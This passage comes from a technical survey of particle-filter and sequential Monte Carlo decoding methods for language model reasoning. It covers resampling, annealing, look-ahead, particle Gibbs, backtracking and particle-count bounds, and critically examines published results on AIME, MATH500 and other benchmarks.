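This floor keeps β from exceeding 1, as intended. Another appendix has t/T instead of 1 − t/T, which would make the temperature rise during the run.

The missing floor probably didn't affect the experiments. When the rule is active, N/ESS is at least 2 and 1 − t/T is at least 1/2, so the temperature is never below 1. A floor would matter if someone extended annealing to the whole run.

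The meaning of T matters more. The length of a solution can't be known in advance, so T is presumably the 300-step limit. A solution that ends after 100 steps would then finish within the first half of that limit, and annealing would stay available until its last line. Scores would shift from flat to sharp only in solutions of more than 150 steps.

Giannone and colleagues also tried a schedule based on the normalised entropy H, with β = H + (1 − H) · t/T. This stays between H and 1 and reaches 1 at the end without a floor. They found the ESS schedule the most consistent of the three they compared, but the entropy schedule is harder to get wrong. (The third, a linear one, also has a misprint. They call it a decay, but its temperature starts at zero and rises.)

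### Look-ahead modulation

Annealing makes the program less sure of a score but adds no information. The second technique of Giannone and colleagues, look-ahead modulation, generates some. Before resampling, the program

1. extends every particle by one more reasoning step,
2. scores the longer text with the PRM,
3. multiplies the particle's weight by that score and normalises,
4. resamples the original prefixes and throws the extra steps away.

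The idea of looking ahead comes from the auxiliary particle filter, which *Online Rolling Controlled Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) traces to 1999 papers by Pitt and Shephard and by Carpenter and colleagues. The filter chooses which particles to copy by multiplying each one's weight by a prediction of how well it will fit the next observation. A tracker can often compute this prediction from a formula, but a decoder has to simulate it. Simulation takes a lot of computation and adds its own randomness, according to *Approximating Analytically-Intractable Likelihood Densities with Deterministic Arithmetic for Optimal Particle Filtering* (2025).

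One simulated step gives only a noisy estimate of a prefix's quality. Suppose a prefix scores 0.9 now, but its next step is a mistake half the time, which drops the score to 0.1. Its weight, the product of the two scores, is 0.81 if the simulated step avoids the mistake and 0.09 if it doesn't, compared with 0.36 for a steady prefix that scores 0.6 both times. When the simulated step avoids the mistake and the prefix gets extra copies as a result, the program discards that step, so each copy still has a 50% chance of making the mistake.

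The program could instead keep the extra step and resample one step later, which would preserve a lucky step but make all the copies share it. Discarding the extra step lets the copies diverge one step earlier, which helps if the prefix is good and the step was ordinary.

Look-ahead modulation also changes the target. The full auxiliary filter avoids this by dividing each survivor's weight by its prediction after resampling, so the prediction only guides the choice of survivors. Look-ahead modulation omits this division, so the look-ahead score still affects the population when the real next step adds its own score. The look-ahead score also has no exponent, so it can undo the annealing. If P and Q keep their scores of 0.9 and 0.3 in the look-ahead, annealing with β = 1/2 reduces the odds of P over Q from 3 to 1.7, and the look-ahead raises them to 5.2.

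A gain from look-ahead modulation could therefore come from looking ahead or from sharper weights, which also raised accuracy in the MATH500 experiment of Golowich and colleagues. A control could multiply by the current score a second time without generating anything extra, but Giannone and colleagues don't report one.

### What the two techniques cost

In the worst case, look-ahead runs at every step of the first half and adds 50% to the computation, but the program ran it much less often. On AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 32 particles, look-ahead raised the average time per problem by 12% over annealing alone.

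Although annealing only involves a few sums, the annealed filter took 37% longer than the plain one with the same 32 particles, and 2.3 times as long as best-of-32. This is probably because it generates longer texts. Giannone and colleagues show that the plain filter settles on shorter answers, while the annealed one produces a mix of short and much longer ones.

Comparisons at equal N therefore slightly favor the annealed filter. It still does well in this setting when running time is roughly equal. With 16 particles, it took slightly longer than best-of-32 and solved six of the 30 problems (20%), while best-of-32 solved three (10%).

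### Results on AIME

The most striking result uses Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off on the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

| Longest text allowed | Best-of-N | Plain particle filter | Annealed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 13.3% | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| 12,000 tokens | 28.8% | 26.6% | 38.9% |

Annealing helped only when the texts could be long. This fits the observation about length, because keeping long solutions doesn't help if the limit cuts them off. With 12,000 tokens, the annealed filter scored higher than the 35.5% that the same model reached in thinking mode with 32,000 tokens, though the thinking-mode score came from a single text.

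Giannone and colleagues do not report the number of particles or runs for this table. 38.9% and 18.9% are 35 and 17 out of 90, which suggests three runs of 30 problems. The gap at 12,000 tokens then averages 3.7 problems per run. If both decoders had a 50% chance of solving each of ten problems, the difference between their three-run averages would typically vary by about 1.3 problems by chance, so the gap is probably more than noise between runs. It is less certain that the gap would hold on another set of 30 problems.

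The paper also prints one AIME 2025 solution in full. The plain filter stopped after 3,206 tokens without an answer, and the annealed filter reached the correct answer, 62, after 5,472. But the longer solution's argument is wrong because it places a point with a negative x-coordinate in the fourth quadrant, where x is positive. Grading only the final answer would miss this error.

### Is the gain largest with few particles?

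Giannone and colleagues write that their method's advantage is greatest with small budgets and shrinks as the number of particles grows, but their tables suggest the opposite. They did five runs each with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles, then averaged the accuracies across budgets in two ways, once giving more weight to the small budgets and once to the large ones. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the plain filter before the arrow and the annealed one after it.

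| Model and test | Weighted to small budgets | Weighted to large budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7.0 → 5.6 | 11.2 → 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 18.1 → 16.1 | 26.1 → 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 2.9 → 3.4 | 7.3 → 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 17.6 → 22.0 | 21.6 → 28.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2024 | 9.4 → 8.8 | 14.5 → 14.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 20.5 → 22.0 | 20.5 → 28.8 |
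| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2025 | 12.6 → 13.4 | 20.3 → 22.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 19.1 → 18.4 | 19.1 → 23.1 |

When the results are weighted toward small budgets, the plain filter wins four of the eight comparisons, and annealing gains 0.3 points on average. When they are weighted toward large budgets, annealing wins all eight and gains 3.9 points on average. This makes sense because two particles almost never trigger the resampling rule, and a larger population has more distinct opening passages to lose.

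Two rows also need checking. The preprint reports the same annealed-filter accuracies at the five budgets (20, 23, 23, 26 and 33%) for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025 and Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024. The averages in the table above match too. This looks like a copying error, though it could be a coincidence, since each number is a count out of 30. The two rows contain the largest gains in the table. Without them, the average gain is 2.6 points for large budgets and −0.6 for small ones. The 13-point gain with 32 particles, cited earlier as evidence for annealing, comes from one of these rows.

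The ICML 2026 abstract claims a relative improvement of up to 50%, but relative figures are not very informative when so few problems are solved. The rise from 11.2% to 17.1% is a 53% relative improvement and amounts to fewer than two additional problems solved out of 30.

On random subsets of 128 problems from larger, easier tests, annealing raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average accuracy over three runs from 60.3% to 66.3% on MATH500, from 22.5% to 25.1% on DeepMath and from 93.6% to 93.9% on GSM8K. The reported error for the 66.3% is ±1.5 points, which is the standard error for 1,000 independent answers. Three runs on 128 problems give only 384 answers, so the standard error would be 2.4 points, or more if the runs tend to fail on the same problems. The gain on MATH500 may well be real, but the other two are within sampling error.

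Adding look-ahead to annealing raised the average in all twelve comparisons with the two Qwen3 models, by 0.2 to 3.8 points, which is about one problem or less. In the best of five runs on AIME 2024, adding look-ahead reduced the number of problems solved by one with Qwen2.5-7B and left it unchanged with both Qwen3 models.

### Scoring by the model's own uncertainty

Many tasks have no PRM. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities as the score. Its intrinsic particle filter multiplies a particle's weight by exp(−entropy) of its latest step, so it favours prefixes that the model continues with confidence. Power-SMC's weights also fall where the model is unsure, but that factor corrects for a sharpened proposal and leads to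 a definite target. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues describe the intrinsic filter's target as a heuristic and don't claim that it represents correct solutions.

Unlike a PRM's score, entropy has no fixed upper limit, so one particle could take all the weight. To prevent this, the program subtracts the population's average entropy from each particle's entropy, divides by the standard deviation, flips the sign and applies a softmax. The printed formula omits the sign flip and would therefore favour the least certain particles. With 16 particles, this step alone can give a particle at most about 80% of the weight, however low its entropy.

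The normalisation also makes negligible differences count as much as large ones. If eight of the 16 particles have an entropy of 0.500 and the other eight 0.501, dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives them scores of +1 and −1, and the odds between them become e² = 7.4. This problem is most likely near the start, when the prefixes are still alike. A lower limit on the standard deviation would prevent it.

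Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues tested the filter on the hardest quarter of each year's AIME problems, which is only seven or eight problems. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 16 particles, steps of 128 tokens and ten random seeds. The table gives the average chance that a single text is correct, with the lowest and highest results across seeds in brackets.

| | Independent texts | Intrinsic filter |
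|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.0% (6.7–29.2) | 22.8% (10.7–36.6) |
| AIME 2025 | 4.9% (1.6–9.4) | 8.3% (2.0–16.1) |
| AIME 2026 | 5.6% (2.0–10.5) | 14.7% (4.9–26.3) |

The averages all rise, but the ranges overlap widely. If the hardest problems were chosen using the same samples that served as the baseline, chance would also make the baseline look too low. Copying one correct lineage raises the measure even when it reduces oracle coverage, which this table does not report.

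Confidence may be a poor guide to quality when a good answer has to cover many points. In one test, a larger model graded answers to 100 hard medical questions from HealthBench against experts' criteria. Choosing the most confident finished answer scored 1.5% below an average answer, but the intrinsic filter scored 8.7% above an average answer. Resampling on low entropy during generation seems to do something other than pick confident endings, though nobody has shown what.

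### Estimating the future of a prefix

For the power distribution, the missing information has an exact form. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds*, show that the probability of a prefix under the power distribution is

π_α(prefix) ∝ π_ref(prefix)^α · z(prefix)

where z(prefix) is the sum of π_ref(ending | prefix)^α over all possible endings. The program knows the first factor from the tokens it has generated. The second is large if a few likely endings remain and small if the probability spreads over many unlikely ones.

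In the example with A and B, A has ten equally likely endings, so its z is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, while B has one ending and a z of 1. Multiplying the weights by z after the first token lowers A's share from the 69% that token-level sharpening gives to the correct 18%, so resampling at that point is less likely to delete B.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate z at the end of each block of tokens and use it only for resampling:

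log(selection weight) = log w + η · log ψ

Here ψ is the estimate of z and η sets its strength. The average of π_ref(ending | prefix)^(α−1) over endings drawn from the base model equals z, so a program can estimate z from short continuations. A small network that reads the model's internal state can also learn to predict this estimate, which avoids generating continuations during decoding. Short continuations miss whatever comes after them, so a 50-token continuation won't capture uncertainty that appears 300 tokens later.

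As with the auxiliary filter, each survivor must then carry a factor of 1/ψ^η to keep the target the same. In their proof about the benefit, Nguyen and colleagues treat selection by ψ as a new proposal and correct for it with weights. In the example, the approximation error depends on 1 + χ², which is 2.2 without look-ahead and falls to its minimum of 1 with the exact z. A bad look-ahead can be much worse than none. If the estimates were reversed, with 1 for A and 0.1 for B, 1 + χ² would rise to 16.

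Their general bound on the error is (4/√N) · √(1 + χ²) + 8χ²/N, for any quantity between −1 and 1. With 16 particles, the bound is at least 1 even when χ² is zero, and in the A/B example without look-ahead it is 2.1, which is more than the largest possible error of 2. The bound shows that lowering χ² helps, but it can't be used to predict how well a small number of particles will do.

Other power samplers differ in whether and where they simulate future tokens. Azizi and colleagues contrast Power-SMC, which simulates none, with a method by Ji and colleagues that runs rollouts to correct each next-token distribution. Nguyen and colleagues simulate only where they resample, and report higher accuracy in less time than earlier training-free decoders.

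*Sampling for Quality* (2026) combines look-ahead with a reward and reports higher scores than Power-SMC in all nine comparisons, by 4 to 31 points. But the reward gives its decoder information that Power-SMC doesn't have, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from look-ahead. Measuring that would require running the same reward with and without look-ahead, at equal computing time.

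## Repair a population that has already committed

Milder scores and gentler resampling slow the loss of prefixes, but they can't restore a lost one. In the runs where Ahmadi and colleagues counted 1.1 surviving lineages out of 16, a better rule at the next resampling step would have had almost no alternatives left to preserve. To recover an alternative, a decoder has to regenerate text from an earlier point or return to a saved prefix. The methods differ mainly in how far back they can go.

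### Rewriting the latest block

A Metropolis–Hastings (MH) move generates a replacement for part of a particle, then decides at random whether to keep the new text or the old. If γ is the intermediate target up to a constant and Q is the distribution that proposes the new text, the program replaces x with x′ with probability

min(1, γ(x′) · Q(x | x′) / (γ(x) · Q(x′ | x)))

If the base model rewrites the last block and the target is π_ref(x) · V̂(x), the base model's probabilities cancel and the acceptance probability is min(1, V̂(x′) / V̂(x)). If the old block scores 0.6 and the new one 0.3, the program accepts the new one half the time. It always accepts a change from 0.3 to 0.6.

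This rule leaves the target unchanged. Suppose these are the only two possible blocks and the base model writes them equally often, so the target gives them shares of 2/3 and 1/3. Half of all proposals are for the other block. In one round, 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6 of the particles move from the better block to the worse one, and 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/6 move the other way, so the shares stay the same. If resampling had left only copies of the better block, repeated moves would bring the worse block back to a third of the population.

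### Rejuvenation with look-ahead

*Sampling for Quality* applies MH moves after each resampling event, but only to duplicated particles whose reward is below a threshold. It proposes a new last block by token-level sharpening with α = 4, and judges the proposal against the power distribution multiplied by the rewards. With S(prefix) again the sum of next-token probabilities raised to the power α, the ratio in the acceptance probability simplifies to

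(product of S, new / old) × (rewards, new / old) × (L̂, new / old)

L̂ uses two sampled continuations to estimate what the rest of the text will contribute. For example, suppose the old block contains three choices between two equally likely tokens, the new block contains two, and all other tokens are certain. Each choice contributes S = 1/8, so the first factor is 8. If the reward rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the second factor is 1.25. If the new block's continuations look twenty times worse, the third is 0.05. The product is 0.5, so the program accepts the new block half the time. Without the look-ahead factor, the product would be 10 and the program would always accept the new block.

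The complete decoder doesn't preserve a single target, for three reasons:

- The particle filter aims at token-level sharpening multiplied by the rewards, while the MH move aims at the power distribution multiplied by the rewards. The paper separates them deliberately, to make generation fast and leave correction to the move.
- The program rewrites only low-reward particles. In the example with scores of 0.6 and 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 would allow moves to the better block but never back, so repeated moves would remove the worse block instead of leaving it with a third.
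- The program estimates L̂ afresh for both versions at every step. Suppose two blocks are equally good, but one always gets an estimate of 1 and the other gets 0 or 2 at random. The program accepts a change to the erratic block 50% of the time and a change to the steady one 75% of the time, so the steady block ends up with 60% instead of half. Storing the current version's estimate until the next accepted change would avoid this.

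The moves also take a lot of computation. On mathematics problems, the decoder runs 16 particles in blocks of 512 tokens and makes two MH steps for each particle it selects. If the continuations are one block long, each step generates five blocks: the proposal, two continuations of the original version and two of the proposed one. Repairing one particle therefore takes ten blocks, while extending the whole population by one block takes 16. Giannone and colleagues leave such moves out of their intrinsic particle filter for this reason.

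The table gives accuracy in percent, first for the filter with the same rewards but no MH moves or look-ahead, then for the full decoder.

| Model | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 → 79.0 | 78.7 → 87.8 | 32.3 → 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.6 → 78.2 | 75.0 → 85.4 | 38.4 → 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 51.6 → 60.4 | 62.8 → 78.1 | 38.8 → 42.4 |

Accuracy rose in all nine settings. The paper attributes the gain to look-ahead, but its algorithm uses look-ahead only to compute the acceptance probability, so this ablation removes the whole Metropolis-Hastings move. Testing the move without look-ahead would show how much of the gain comes from rewriting alone.

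Both versions used 16 particles, so the full decoder also generated more text. A comparison on 82 HumanEval problems suggests that the extra text doesn't explain the whole gain. The plain filter stopped improving at about 73%, while the full decoder reached 94% with about 144,000 tokens per problem. However, the HumanEval reward comes partly from running unit tests, so if the same tests determine the final score, the decoder is partly retrying until its program passes.

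### Why a rewrite of the last block can't undo an early choice

These moves keep everything before the current block fixed, so they can change the opening only at the first resampling event, when the current block is the whole text. After that, if every particle begins by factoring, rewriting later blocks may correct the algebra but will never produce a solution that begins with substitution. The acceptance rule keeps the target distribution unchanged, but it doesn't ensure that the moves can reach every text with nonzero probability under it.

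A longer rewrite changes earlier parts of the text but discards more of what the filter selected. A program that rewrites the whole text from the prompt is doing little more than drawing independent texts. Suppose the current text is complete and correct, the reward is 0 or 1, and the base model solves the problem 20% of the time. The program then accepts one proposal in five, and far fewer on harder problems.

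### Particle Gibbs: run the filter again with one text held fixed

Particle Gibbs makes long rewrites practical by using a particle filter to construct them. Andrieu, Doucet and Holenstein introduced the method in 2010 in *Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo methods*, and Dang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Refinement*, applied it to masked diffusion models. One round works as follows:

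1. Take a complete text as the reference. The first one can come from ordinary decoding.
2. Start k particles. One follows the reference exactly, and the other k − 1 start from scratch.
3. At each resampling event, weight all k particles and draw k − 1 of them with replacement. The reference keeps its own place, and other particles can become copies of its current prefix.
4. At the end, draw one of the k complete texts by weight. It becomes the reference for the next round.

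If the reference is a draw from the target, its replacement is too, even with only two particles. Running more rounds therefore brings the output closer to the target, whereas running a small filter repeatedly and independently would repeat the same bias. Dang and colleagues assume that the intermediate scores are exact when they state the convergence result.

Their pseudocode, however, applies the intended tilt, exp(reward/β), twice by mistake. The last resampling event already brings the population to this tilt, but the program then draws the next reference with probability proportional to exp(reward/β) again. As printed, the method therefore targets exp(2 · reward/β). Drawing the next reference with equal probabilities after that event would fix the error.

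Particle Gibbs can change the first line of a text. If the reference begins by factoring and k = 8, at least one of the seven new particles begins with substitution in 1 − 0.8⁷ = 79% of rounds. That particle still has to survive, and the reference has an advantage because resampling can't delete it.

The advantage grows with the number of resampling events. In the main experiment, Dang and colleagues used k = 8 particles and resampled after each of 16 blocks. If all weights are equal and the program resamples 15 times before the final draw, that draw avoids the reference with probability 7/8, and so does the chosen text's ancestor at each earlier event. Only (7/8)¹⁶ = 12% of rounds therefore return a text with a new first block. Over four rounds, the first block changes in about 40% of runs. With 32 particles, a single round changes it 60% of the time.

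### Ancestor sampling

Statisticians use ancestor sampling to weaken the reference's hold on the population. At each event, the program keeps the rest of the reference but redraws the prefix that comes before it. It chooses prefix i with probability proportional to

wᵢ · π_ref(rest of reference | prefix i) · r(joined text) / V̂(prefix i)

The reference can then get a new beginning while keeping its ending. This works well in tracking, where the later path of a target often depends on little more than its current position and speed.

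In text, the ending has to make sense after the new prefix. If each of the remaining 200 tokens is 5% less likely after another prefix, the second factor favours the old prefix by about 28,500 to 1. An ending that refers to the two numbers found earlier by factoring would fit a substitution solution much worse than that. Ancestor sampling should therefore help most when prefixes differ only in wording, and least when they take different approaches. The algorithm of Dang and colleagues doesn't include ancestor sampling.

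### Results of repeated rounds

Dang and colleagues tested particle Gibbs on GSM8K with LLaDA-8B-Instruct and a mathematics PRM. They compared methods by the total number of particles over all rounds. Two rounds of eight particles solved 93.25% of the problems, while ordinary SMC with 16 particles solved 92.32%. Across the budgets they tested, a fixed number of rounds improved accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 points. With 1,319 problems, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.7 points, so the evidence for this gain is weak.

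A second version starts from a greedily decoded text and adds rounds only if the reward is below a threshold. It reached 90.07% with an average of 2.9 particles, while SMC with four particles reached 88.55%. Some of this gain probably comes from stopping early on easy problems, which an ordinary filter could also do. Giving SMC the same starting text and stopping rule would isolate the effect of the rounds.

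Reserving a place for the reference hurts performance in a small population. With four particles, a smaller diffusion model wrote sentences that a classifier judged grammatical 77.3% of the time under particle Gibbs and 91.7% under SMC. With 64 particles, the rates were 99.1% and 97.5%. These runs used only one round, so they don't measure the benefit of repetition.

Dang and colleagues also report that the final ESS rose over eight rounds from 5.6 to 7.8 out of a possible 8, which they interpret as convergence. But the ESS is also high if most particles are copies of the reference. Counting how many final texts share the reference's first block would distinguish convergence from a stuck chain.

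### Deleting tokens as well as adding them

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, avoid fixed paths altogether. Their algorithm, VGB, keeps one text and can shorten it as well as extend it. At each move it does nothing with probability 1/2, which the convergence proof requires. Otherwise, it chooses between deleting the last step and appending a new one, with these weights:

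- delete the last step: V̂(prefix)
- append step a: π_ref(a | prefix) · V̂(prefix + a)

If the scores are exact, the weights for appending add up to V*(prefix), so VGB deletes and appends equally often, except at the prompt and at complete texts. A walk that moves up and down at random needs about H² moves to cover H steps, which is why VGB's running time is quadratic.

When scores are wrong, VGB is more likely to backtrack from overrated prefixes. Take the earlier prefixes P and Q, which have true success rates of 30% and 25% but scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Suppose the base model writes P half the time and Q half the time, and the next step completes the text. From the prompt, VGB chooses P 75% of the time. At P, the weight for deleting is 0.9 and the weights for appending total 0.30, so VGB goes back 75% of the time. At Q, the corresponding weights are 0.3 and 0.25, so it goes back 55% of the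 time.

| Procedure | Share of finished texts that begin with Q |
|---|---|
| Never delete | 25% |
| Stop at the first complete text | 38% |
| Continue the walk for a long time | 45% (correct) |

The bad scores affect how often VGB visits unfinished prefixes, but over a long walk they don't affect the proportions of complete texts. That holds only if VGB uses the exact reward for complete texts. Rohatgi and colleagues stop the walk at the first complete text in their experiments to save time, and they acknowledge that this can bias the output. The second row of the table shows how large that bias can be.

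### What VGB guarantees and what it costs

Rohatgi and colleagues assume that every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and that the final reward is exact. They prove that VGB gets close to its long-run distribution in about

H² · (1 + ε)⁴

moves, up to logarithmic factors. Scores that are wrong by up to a factor of three thus add a factor of at most 81 to this bound, regardless of the text's length. Without backtracking, even small errors can compound. In one of their examples, the distance from the target grows with ε√H until the sampler fails completely.

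The walk may end on an unfinished text. Its chance of ending on a complete one is only guaranteed to be at least of order 1/H, so the program may have to repeat the walk about H times, for a total of H³ moves. Making the walk stay longer at complete texts reduces the total to about H².

Step size therefore strongly affects the number of moves needed. Ignoring constants, a text of 500 tokens needs 250,000 moves if each step is a token, but a solution of ten lines needs only 100 if each step is a line. Each longer step takes more work, though, because the program can't list every possible next line and has to sample candidates and reject some.

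A weaker result covers scores that are accurate only on average over prefixes of texts from the target. It doesn't require the exact final reward, but VGB may take about H⁵ moves, and the result guarantees only that VGB doesn't produce typical good texts far less often than the target does.

The experiments use short texts. On strings of 32 brackets, no setting of the block-based baselines beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than the same sampler without backtracking (an error of 70 versus 92). It did not match the mix of data types any better, and 37% of the outputs were distinct with either method. Rohatgi and colleagues note that most of the benefits require extra computation.

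### How backtracking resembles a particle filter

Golowich and colleagues show that a run of VGB can be coupled with a run of a certain particle filter, meaning that one can construct the two together so that their random choices correspond. The weights above suggest why. Before VGB deletes the last step of a prefix, it appends step a an average of

π_ref(a | prefix) · V̂(prefix + a) / V̂(prefix)

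times. This is the probability of the step multiplied by its weight under the ratio rule. In the example, VGB makes 0.30/0.9 = 0.33 extensions per visit to P and 0.25/0.3 = 0.83 per visit to Q, which are the same weights that the filter gave their copies earlier.

A filter creates these descendants in parallel, while VGB creates them one at a time and returns to the parent between them. Golowich and colleagues put SMC's parallel running time at order H, compared with at least order H² for VGB, whose moves must run in sequence. VGB's advantage is that it can return to the prompt and choose another opening.

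### Returning to a pool of earlier prefixes

A decoder can also save old prefixes and extend them later. *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) keeps the text and score of earlier prefixes in a pool. Each round adds N new prefixes, so the pool grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The decoder caches the model's computations only for the newest prefixes, so it has to redo them when it returns to an old one.

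Saving a prefix doesn't ensure the program will use it. P keeps its score of 0.9 even after all its continuations have fallen to 0.3, so a program that always extends the highest-scoring prefixes keeps returning to P. Tran and colleagues call this the blocker problem. Their Subpool Selection method draws a random subset of the pool and extends the best prefixes in it. If the program extends one prefix at a time and each prefix in the pool has an independent 50% chance of entering the subset, it picks the third-best prefix one time in eight.

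Their other method, Power Backtrack SMC, draws both the prefixes to extend and the prefixes to retain according to their weights. Unlike Subpool Selection, which never removes a prefix from the pool, it can lose prefixes because it resamples the whole pool with replacement at every round. With eight prefixes in the first round, it makes eight draws for extension and eight for retention. A prefix with weight 0.05 therefore disappears with probability 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 44%, compared with 66% under ordinary multinomial resampling.

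The weights of Power Backtrack SMC correct for the mixture of old and new prefixes. Tran and colleagues prove that with enough particles, the pool follows

π_ref(prefix) · (PRM score)^β

over prefixes of every length reached so far. This is a well-defined target, but it isn't the tilted distribution over complete texts. The program also returns the top-ranked final candidate instead of drawing one at random.

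The fairest test of the pool compares Power Backtrack SMC using eight prefixes per round against the same weighting with 16 prefixes and no pool, because the two generated nearly the same number of tokens. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| | Without pool | With pool |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva Math | 39.2% | 41.8% |
| MATH500 | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| AMC23 | 63.0% | 66.5% |
| AIME24 | 16.0% | 19.3% |
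| Average tokens per problem | 17,358 | 17,266 |

Accuracy rose on all four sets, though the gain on AIME24 is one problem out of 30. Without the power β, the average gain was 3.2 points, but the decoder with the pool used 29% more tokens. Subpool Selection beat greedy selection from the same pool by 3.1 points on average and used fewer tokens, which suggests that access to old prefixes helps more when the program doesn't always choose the highest scores.

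### Choosing a repair

| Method | Earliest text it can change | Main cost | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MH move on the last block | Start of the current block | One new block per attempt, plus any look-ahead | Kept if the program doesn't select particles by score |
| Particle Gibbs | First token, but rarely with few particles | One full run of the filter per round | Kept with two or more particles |
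| VGB | First token | About H² moves in sequence | Reached by the full walk with an exact final reward |
| Power Backtrack SMC | First step, while its prefix remains in the pool | Storage and recomputed caches | PRM score to a power, over prefixes of all lengths |

The four papers use different tasks and models, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. The lineage log can narrow the choice. If most lineages disappear in the first few steps, rewriting the last block comes too late, and a pool or another round of particle Gibbs is more useful. If several approaches survive but each has many identical copies, an MH move right after resampling can make those copies differ again. VGB is practical when a text has few steps and the program can check the finished text exactly, as with short code that must pass a known set of tests.

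## Choose the number of particles

Most published decoders for language models use 2 to 128 particles, while the best general guarantees of accuracy can require a million. The guarantees cover worst cases, so you can't use them to pick N, but they show which properties of a task make a small population fail.

### Two quantities that set the error

Golowich and colleagues bound the error of SMC under the ratio rule with two quantities. The first is action-level coverage, C_act, the largest factor by which a single step can raise the true value:

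V*(longer prefix) ≤ C_act · V*(prefix)

This factor is also the ratio of the step's probability under the target to its probability under the base model. In the factoring example, opening with substitution raises the value from 0.2 to 0.6, so C_act is at least 3. On a problem that the base model solves once in 1,024 attempts, the value rises from 1/1,024 to 1 over the course of a correct solution. If ten lines each double the value, C_act can be as low as 2. If one insight accounts for the whole rise, C_act is 1,024, and a population of 32 particles will usually not contain that insight.

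The second quantity, C_χ², is the largest χ² divergence at any step between the true intermediate target, π_ref · V*, and the estimated one, π_ref · V̂. It measures how far the scores are from the true values. At each step the divergence equals

(average of V̂/V*) × (average of V*/V̂) − 1

where both averages run over prefixes of texts from π*. A constant factor in the scores cancels. For the prefixes P and Q, which have success rates of 30% and 25% but scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.22. If every score is within a factor of three of the true value, it is at most 1.8.

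The error itself is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of texts. If the target opens with substitution 60% of the time and the error is 0.1, the decoder does so between 50% and 70% of the time. With an exact reward of 0 or 1, an error of 0.1 also means that at least 90% of the returned texts are correct. The bound is

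error ≤ √(H² · C_act · (C_χ² + 1) / N)

For H = 50 steps, C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, the numerator is 10,000, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires a million particles.

### Why the bound holds

During a run, the program can compute an estimate Ẑ of Z, the base model's expected reward, by multiplying the prompt's score by the average weights from all the steps. Averaged over many runs, Ẑ times the final weight of a text x is exactly Z · π*(x). If Ẑ were the same in every run, the outputs would therefore follow π* exactly. The error arises because Ẑ varies between runs, but each run returns one text regardless of its Ẑ. Golowich and colleagues show that the error is at most the average of |Ẑ − Z|, divided by 2Z.

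They then follow the expected final value of Ẑ as the run proceeds. With the true values one could compute it at any step, as the running estimate times the population's weighted average of V*/V̂. It changes only through chance in the N new draws, and the average change in one step is at most √(C_act(C_χ² + 1)/N) of Z. Adding these changes over H steps gives the bound. (The printed version drops the factor of 1/2 from the first part of the proof. Keeping it would reduce the million particles to 250,000.)

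Whether the H² in the bound can be improved is an open question. Chance errors normally cancel in part. If they did so here, the total error would be proportional to √H instead of H, and 20,000 particles would be enough under the printed constants. The usual proof of this adds variances, but here the variance can become very large. In one counterexample, a very rare opening has a score that doubles at every step for the first half of the text and halves at every step for the second half, although its true value never changes. The χ² divergence stays below 2, but with H = 50 the variance of the running estimate reaches about 34 million divided by N.

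A few prefixes scored far too low can also inflate C_χ². Suppose 1% of the target's prefixes at some step score a millionth of what they should. The divergence is then about 10,000, and the required N grows by a factor of 5,000. Golowich and colleagues prove another bound for such cases. It treats the 1% as lost and adds it to the error.

### What a user with 32 particles learns

With N = 32 and the same H, C_act and C_χ², the bound is 17.7. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information about the error.

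The bound is loose even in simple cases. Suppose the base model solves a problem 20% of the time and the whole solution counts as one step. SMC then generates N complete texts and returns a correct one if any are correct, so its error is 0.8ᴺ. Generating 11 texts brings the error below 0.1. With H = 1, C_act = 5 and no intermediate scores, the bound requires 500 texts.

It is more useful for comparing changes to a decoder. Better scores lower C_χ², and a proposal closer to the target lowers the coverage term. Longer steps lower H but can raise C_act, because the rises within a step multiply. For example, if H is 50 and C_act is 2, H² · C_act is 5,000. Merging the 50 steps into 25 raises C_act to at most 4, so the product falls to 2,500 or less. Merging them into five could raise C_act to 1,024 and the product to 25,600.

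The bound also applies to one text drawn by weight from each run, with the error averaged over runs. It can therefore hold even when a run finishes with 32 copies of one text, as can the unbiasedness of a resampling rule, and it gives no estimate of oracle coverage.

### A guarantee based on consecutive scores

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the quality of the scores differently. Their Bellman error ε compares the score of a prefix with the average score one step later. The two agree when the scores are exact, and otherwise they may differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε. If no step changes the score by more than a factor of L in either direction, an error of δ needs at most

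N = L⁶ · H · (1 + ε)^(6(H − 1)) / (2δ)

For L = 2, H = 50 and δ = 0.1, this gives 16,000 particles when ε = 0, 5.4 million when ε = 0.02, and 2 × 10¹⁶ when ε = 0.1. The prefix P has a score of 0.9 and an average score of 0.30 at the next step, so its ε is 2.

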